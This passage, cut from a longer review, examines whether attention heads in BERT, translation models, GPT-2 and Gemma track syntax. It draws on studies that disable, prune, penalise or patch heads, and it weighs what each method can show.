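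Evidence from larger models is less direct. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) says there is ample evidence of syntactic heads in large language models, but four of the five works it cites are 2018 and 2019 studies of translation models or BERT and its relatives. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) tested newer models by replacing the output of one head with its output for a different input. In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, single heads strongly influenced the sentence structure of a translation, while in mGPT the effect was spread over more heads. These results show that a head can affect syntax, but they don't show that its attention map links subjects to verbs.

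Some grammatical processing may not depend mainly on attention. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) looked for the units in large models that respond most to grammatical errors. These were mostly in the feed-forward networks for subject-verb agreement, but mostly in the attention steps for reflexive pronouns and other relations that often span longer distances. Attention must still bring the subject's number to the verb, but an attention map would omit much of the processing that follows.

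### Which versions of the claim hold up

Some of BERT's heads track particular grammatical relations. Heads for direct objects and determiners perform far better than position or selection can explain, and they appear in both sizes of BERT. The heads also encode syntax as a group, since a simple probe can recover much of a parse tree from their combined attention weights. But no single head has an attention map that amounts to a parse tree, whether of dependencies or phrases.

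Rogers and colleagues made a different claim, that *most* heads don't directly encode non-trivial linguistic information. Finding nine specialists among 144 heads is compatible with this claim, but these experiments can't confirm it because they report only the best head for each relation. Pande and colleagues counted syntactic heads, but most of those heads also attended to neighbouring words. To find the proportion of heads that track grammatical relations, one would have to compare every head with a fixed-offset baseline on every relation, choosing heads on one set of sentences and testing them on another. Even then, a head could track a relation without being necessary to the model, as *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found for some heads in a newer model.

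## What happens when heads are disabled or kept from tracking syntax?

A head whose attention map follows direct objects might still be useless to the model. To test this, researchers have switched heads off in trained models, copied their outputs from one sentence to another, and trained BERT with a penalty on syntactic attention. Only 19% of the syntax studies in the review by Graichen and colleagues intervened on a model, while the rest only observed it.

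### Switching off heads in BERT

Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads in their fine-tuned models by setting every attention weight to 1/*L*, where *L* is the number of tokens in the input. In an input of 20 tokens, each token gets a weight of 0.05. A disabled head still passes on information, but it gives every token the same average over the input and can no longer weight some tokens more than others.

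On every task, disabling some heads lowered the score and disabling others raised it. The largest gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 points on STS-B to 1.2 points on MRPC. On MRPC and RTE, disabling a random head raised the score slightly on average. Disabling all twelve heads in the first layer raised accuracy on RTE by 3.2 points but lowered scores on QNLI and MNLI by up to 0.2 points. Kovaleva and colleagues conclude that BERT has more parameters than it needs for these tasks.

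The gains are weaker evidence than the absence of large losses. RTE has only 277 validation examples, so a gain of 3.2 points is about nine more correct answers. With 144 heads and twelve layers to choose from, the best result on such a small set will usually beat the full model by luck alone.

Giving a head equal weights also differs from removing it. The head in the earlier example gives SEP a weight of 0.9 and "studio" 0.1, so it adds very little to the vector for "sold". With weights of 0.5 each, its output would be about four and a half times as long. Disabling a head by equalizing its weights can therefore make it add more to the vectors.

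In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) replaced the head's output with zeros instead. They tested a BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI and a large English-to-French translation model with 16 heads per layer. Most heads in both models made little difference when removed individually. Of the 96 heads that process the English text in the translation model, only eight significantly changed translation quality when removed, and removing four of those eight improved it.

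They then removed all the heads in a layer except the best one. In BERT, this changed accuracy by between −0.96 and +0.10 percentage points, depending on the layer, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The result held when they chose the best head on separate data. The translation model was affected more. Keeping only one head in its last layer of attention from the French text to the English text lowered its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, by 13.6 points from 36.

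These tests altered one layer at a time. To remove heads from the whole model, Michel and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a number $\xi_h$, normally 1, and measured how strongly the loss $\mathcal{L}$ responds to it:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

They removed the heads with the lowest scores first, a tenth of the total at a time. BERT could lose about 40% of its heads without a noticeable effect, and the translation model about 20%. Beyond that, performance dropped sharply. BERT therefore needs many of its heads, even though it can do without almost any single one.

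### Why a dispensable head may still carry grammar

Suppose two heads both link objects to their verbs, and a model gets 90% of some test right with either head and 60% with neither. Disabling either head alone doesn't lower the score, but disabling both lowers it by 30 points. Testing heads one at a time could therefore wrongly suggest that the model doesn't need to link objects to verbs. Michel and colleagues limit their conclusion accordingly, saying that most heads are redundant "given the rest of the model".

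Heads may be able to replace each other, which would explain why removing one does little harm while removing many causes a sharp drop, though many small losses could also add up to such a drop. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the two frame-semantics heads only one at a time, so other heads could have compensated there too.

Specialisation and redundancy can have the same source. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified model of attention in which *H* heads have to detect *F* hidden features. After training, one could remove close to *H* − *F* heads without a serious loss. With eight heads and three features, that is about five heads, and the remaining three would be highly specialised. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) also predicts that heads specialise and that some can be removed safely. It argues that splitting the key vectors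 among several heads reduces interference between relations, until each head's share becomes too small.

There is evidence that different sets of components can do the same grammatical task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 circuits for subject–verb agreement from five models. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that can do a task largely on its own. The circuits' structure varied about as much between two samples of equally frequent words as between rare and common words, so much of the variation probably comes from the extraction method. Still, the circuits kept about 90% of the full models' accuracy on average, and never less than 81%.

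### Which heads survive pruning in a translation model

If a model has to give up most of its heads, the ones it keeps should reveal which functions it needs. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, tried this on models that translate from English into Russian, German and French. They concentrated on the encoder, the part that processes the English text, which has six layers of eight heads. They first identified three kinds of specialised head:

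- Positional heads give their largest weight to the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time.
- Syntactic heads find the words in a grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than the best fixed position.
- One head in the first layer attends to the rarest words of the sentence. In a model trained on film subtitles, it picked the single rarest word 66% of the time, not counting sentences made up entirely of very common words.

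The syntactic heads resemble those in BERT. In the subtitle model, the best head linked 84% of objects to their verbs, compared with 46% for always choosing the same relative position. For linking verbs to their subjects, the figures were 77% and 45%. In a model trained on the more formal texts of the WMT collection, the best head beat the fixed position by only 10 percentage points for subjects. Voita and colleagues suggest that translating subtitles requires closer attention to the subject because subtitles contain many first- and second-person verbs, whereas 91% of subjects in the WMT data are in the third person.

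To prune heads, they multiplied the output of each head *i* by a gate $g_i$, where 1 leaves the head unchanged and 0 removes it. Ideally, one would add a penalty for each open gate to the training loss. But the number of open gates jumps from one whole number to the next, and training by gradients needs a quantity that changes smoothly. Voita and colleagues therefore made each gate random, with some probability of being exactly 0 and some probability of being exactly 1. Training adjusts these probabilities through the parameters $\phi_i$:

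$$L = L_{\mathrm{translation}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \big(1 - P(g_i = 0 \mid \phi_i)\big)$$

The sum is the expected number of open gates. If four heads had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 of staying open, the sum would be 2. The constant λ sets the penalty per open head, so training tends to close a gate unless its head improves the translations enough to outweigh the penalty. By the end of training, nearly all gates were either almost certainly open or almost certainly closed. Voita and colleagues varied λ to obtain models with different numbers of heads.

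The subtitle model lost only 0.25 BLEU when it kept four of its 48 encoder heads. On the harder WMT texts, a model with ten heads stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. With 17 heads left, the subtitle model still had positional heads, syntactic heads for all the relations identified earlier, and the rare-word head. Voita and colleagues conclude that specialised heads are removed last and are therefore the most important for translation.

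These models lost far more heads than those of Michel and colleagues, probably because Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder while the gates closed. The remaining heads could take over functions from the ones that were removed. The researchers kept the decoder's parameters fixed so that these functions wouldn't move there instead. With fewer heads left, some positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well. The surviving heads are therefore weaker evidence of what the model depends on than the surviving functions.

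In another experiment, they put gates on all 144 heads of the WMT model, including those used to generate the Russian text. They also trained models from scratch with only the heads that remained after pruning.

| Heads kept | BLEU after pruning | BLEU when trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | 29.6 | – |
| 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

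The models that started with many heads did better than those that never had them, so spare heads may help a model learn useful functions during training, even if it can later work without them.

### Which heads survive pruning in BERT

Prasanna and colleagues found much less evidence that BERT's important heads are linguistic. They fine-tuned BERT on each GLUE task five times and used the importance score of Michel and colleagues to remove heads and feed-forward networks for as long as the model kept 90% of its full performance. The heads that survived all five runs were not especially likely to show the heterogeneous pattern, the one that might be linguistic, which is consistent with the correlation of 0.015. They had more vertical and block maps than BERT's heads in general.

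Prasanna and colleagues repeated the classification with Kobayashi and colleagues' norm-based measure. Attention to special tokens shrank, but the correlation between a head surviving and having a heterogeneous map was still only 0.025.

The surviving heads also varied from run to run. Agreement among the five runs ranged from 0.15 to 0.32, depending on the task, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If success on these tasks depended on particular heads with grammatical knowledge, we would expect the same heads to survive each time. Instead, most heads had similarly low importance scores, and removing any one of them would hurt performance about equally.

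Even the heads and networks that pruning had removed were useful after retraining. Prasanna and colleagues built models mostly from these parts, restored their pre-trained values and fine-tuned them again. The models averaged 67 out of 100 on GLUE, about the same as older recurrent networks with pre-trained word vectors (66 to 68). Similar models with random starting values scored 52.

Some of BERT's redundancy lies outside the heads. Pruning left 22% of the heads when only heads could be removed, but 49% when feed-forward networks could be removed too. The heads apparently do work that the feed-forward networks can do when they are present, so a head that looks dispensable in the full model may become important in a reduced one.

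The two pruning studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Voita and colleagues identified syntactic heads by which words they link, whereas Prasanna and colleagues' heterogeneous pattern describes only the shape of an attention map, and many heads with diagonal maps could also track grammar. Translating into Russian also requires getting case and agreement right, while a model can solve much of GLUE without grammar. Prasanna and colleagues allow that linguistic information may be in combinations of heads rather than in single ones.

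### Removing the heads behind one property

Another approach is to look for the heads that a model needs for one linguistic property and remove them all together, so that they can't replace each other. *Probing via Prompting* did this with GPT-2, which, like BERT-base, has 144 heads. The model receives a sentence followed by a word or phrase from it and has to predict the linguistic label as the next token. Training adjusts only a series of vectors placed before the input and a set of gates, which keep the 96 most useful heads for each task.

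| Property | All heads | Best 96 heads | Other 48 heads | Most common label | Rise in prediction loss without the best 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 94.3 | 93.2 | 1.9 | 12.6 | 3.79 |
| Constituents | 86.7 | 84.6 | 7.7 | 35.7 | 3.75 |
| Entity type | 93.8 | 90.0 | 4.5 | 15.9 | 4.22 |
| Semantic roles | 85.5 | 70.3 | 1.7 | 33.4 | 3.62 |
| Coreference | 90.5 | 85.5 | 58.1 | 78.3 | 3.97 |

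The last column shows how much worse GPT-2 became at predicting ordinary text. Removing 96 random heads raised the loss by 3.52, less than removing the heads for any of the properties. Among the properties, the increase was largest for entity types and smallest for semantic roles. As in amnesic probing, how well a probe could read a property did not indicate how much the model's predictions depended on it.

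This intervention is blunt, though. Removing 96 random heads raises perplexity from about 31 (a loss of 3.42) to over 1,000. At that point the model can barely predict English, and the differences between properties are small in comparison. Accuracy below that of always guessing the most common label also suggests a broken model rather than one that has lost a single property. Showing that the 96 heads were specific to a property would require comparing them with 96 random heads on the linguistic tasks too.

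On average, the best heads for semantic roles were in the lowest layers, followed by those for coreference, constituents and entity types. The heads for parts of speech, the most basic syntactic task, were in the highest. A standard probe on the same model gave roughly the classical order, with parts of speech at the bottom, so the order depended on how it was measured.

### Keeping BERT from developing syntactic heads

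Disabling a head in a trained model can make the head seem less or more important than it is. A useful head may seem useless because the model has a substitute for it. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, describe the opposite error by comparing a head to the human tailbone. Other parts of the model may have adapted to the head's output, so removing it causes damage even though a model without it could have learned the task just as well. They therefore intervened during training.

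They trained BERT-base from random starting values and tracked syntactic attention structure, their term for the tendency of particular heads to attend to particular grammatical relations. They measured it with Clark and colleagues' test, choosing the best head for each relation and calculating the UAS over all relations.

In all three training runs, the structure appeared abruptly, with UAS rising sharply within a brief window and then levelling off. Scores on the grammar benchmark BLiMP began to climb steeply just afterwards. Both changes happened during a steep drop in BERT's training loss that lasted 20,000 to 30,000 steps. The jumps remained when Chen and colleagues replaced the accuracy scores with continuous measures, so they are not just the result of counting answers as right or wrong.

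The order suggests that syntactic heads make grammatical ability possible, but something else could have caused both. To test this, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma_{ij}$$

$L_{\mathrm{MLM}}$ is BERT's normal loss for predicting masked words, and the sum covers every pair of words that a parser links by a dependency. For a pair *i* and *j*, the score $\gamma_{ij}$ is the largest attention weight that any head gives from *i* to *j*, plus the largest that any head gives from *j* to *i*. A positive λ penalizes attention between linked words, and a negative λ rewards it. With λ = 0.001, a text with 400 linked pairs and an average γ of 1.2 would add a penalty of 0.48, which is substantial next to a normal loss of about 2.

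Because γ uses the maximum over all heads, this method also handles redundancy. If one head stops linking objects to verbs and another takes over, the penalty stays the same, so the pattern has to disappear from every head to avoid the penalty.

Chen and colleagues compared normal training with three alternatives, averaging over three runs of each. GLUE and BLiMP scores are percentages, and guessing would give 50% on BLiMP.

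| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | GLUE, 100,000 | GLUE, 300,000 | BLiMP, 100,000 | BLiMP, 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 75 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 59 | 63 | 74 | 77 |
| Punished throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 69 | 73 | 67 | 62 |
| Punished for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 74 | 75 | 75 | 76 |

Penalizing syntactic attention throughout training lowered BLiMP accuracy by 7 points at 100,000 steps and by 13 points at 300,000. The later figure is less certain because the standard error was 5 points for both models. Neither UAS nor BLiMP accuracy clearly showed its usual abrupt rise. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability to develop, though they acknowledge that the penalized models eventually develop other ways to represent some of the grammar.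 Their conclusion is too strong as a general statement, since these models still did better than guessing.

After 300,000 steps, a BERT that had been kept from developing syntactic heads from the start scored 73 on GLUE, compared with 74 for a normal BERT. GLUE is therefore a poor test of whether such heads matter. Kovaleva and colleagues could disable heads without harming GLUE scores, but this may reflect the limits of GLUE more than the unimportance of the heads.

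Rewarding syntactic attention improved the loss early in training but worsened it later. GLUE scores dropped by more than 10 points, while BLiMP scores hardly changed. Among 25 BERT models that differed only in random seed, UAS did not correlate with BLiMP accuracy either. Chen and colleagues suspect that syntactic attention only has to reach some threshold. If all 25 models had passed it, further differences in UAS wouldn't matter.

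Syntactic attention also seems to compete with another way of predicting words. When Chen and colleagues penalized it, the loss dropped earlier than usual, around 6,000 steps. The model improved first at using long stretches of context and later at using shorter ones, and it attended less to nearby words. Lifting the penalty before this drop, after 3,000 steps, made the syntactic heads appear sooner and gave a slightly better model at 100,000 steps, though the advantage was gone by 300,000. Lifting it during the drop gave the worst results. If the penalty lasted much longer, UAS never rose abruptly.

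Some of the damage to BLiMP scores could come from losing local context rather than grammar, because grammatically related words in English are often neighbours and penalising attention between them also penalises attention to nearby words. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their intervention may have affected something closely associated with syntactic attention. Penalising attention between unrelated words at the same distances would help to separate the two effects. However, grammatical ability always emerged after the syntactic heads, even when the researchers changed when those heads appeared, which supports the researchers' interpretation.

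### Following agreement through single heads

More recent studies trace how heads contribute to a single grammatical decision. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) examines how Gemma 2B, a Google model that predicts the next word, chooses between "has" and "have". It uses pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "the executive that embarrassed the manager" and "the executives that embarrassed the manager".

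Their main method was activation patching. They ran the model on both sentences, then reran it on the plural one, replacing a single head's output with its output from the singular one. If this made "has" more likely relative to "have", the head carried information about number. Unlike switching a head off, patching gives the rest of the model an output that the head could normally produce.

The seventh head in layer 13 had the largest effect. Its outputs for singular and plural subjects differed mainly along a single direction in the vector space. The feed-forward network in the same layer then used this signal. One of its units responded positively to plural subjects, promoting verbs like "are" and "were", and negatively to singular ones, promoting verbs like "is" and "has". Feed-forward networks like this one had most of the direct influence on the choice of verb.

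The same head and the same unit did this work in Spanish. Ferrando and Costa-jussà tested the connection by adding a multiple of the English number direction *u* to the head's output *o* in Spanish sentences:

$$o' = o \pm \alpha u$$

Adding the direction made the model choose plural verbs for singular subjects, and subtracting it did the reverse. The most likely words other than verbs mostly stayed the same. The researchers found a similar head in both Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction fully reversed the choice only for plural subjects.

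A search for heads that link verbs to subjects would have missed the most important head for agreement in Gemma 2B, because that head attended broadly to the preceding words rather than mainly to the subject. Another head, in layer 17, did focus on the subject but had a smaller effect. By layer 13, other words in the sentence already carried the subject's number, much as Lasri and colleagues found in BERT, so a head could get the number without attending to the subject.

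Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, extended activation patching to 29 languages and five families of next-word models. They gave the models prompts of the form "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he" and patched in head outputs from the same prompt with another pronoun. They measured how much of the original preference for the correct ending each head restored:

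$$M(h) = \frac{\Delta_{\mathrm{patched}} - \Delta_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\mathrm{clean}} - \Delta_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}$$

Here Δ is the model's preference for the correct ending over the competing one, measured in three runs. The clean run has the right pronoun, the corrupted run has the wrong one, and the patched run has the wrong one but uses head *h*'s output from the clean run. If the preference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the head restores half of the drop.

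Similar sets of heads mattered for languages that mark person and number on the verb. These sets had much less in common with those for languages such as Chinese and Swedish, which don't mark either in the forms tested. The heads used for English were more like the first group's when the verb took its third-person "-s". This difference within English suggests that the heads respond to the need for agreement and not just to the language of the prompt.

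The heads with the largest effects gave the pronoun an average of 29% of their attention in languages with agreement and 18% in those without. Gidi and colleagues also report that heads shared by two languages distributed their attention very similarly in both. This is weak evidence that the heads have the same function in both languages, because the comparison covered only the shares of attention going to the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else. The prompts also resemble a grammar exercise, and the study kept only cases that the model got right, so the same heads may not be responsible for agreement in ordinary sentences.
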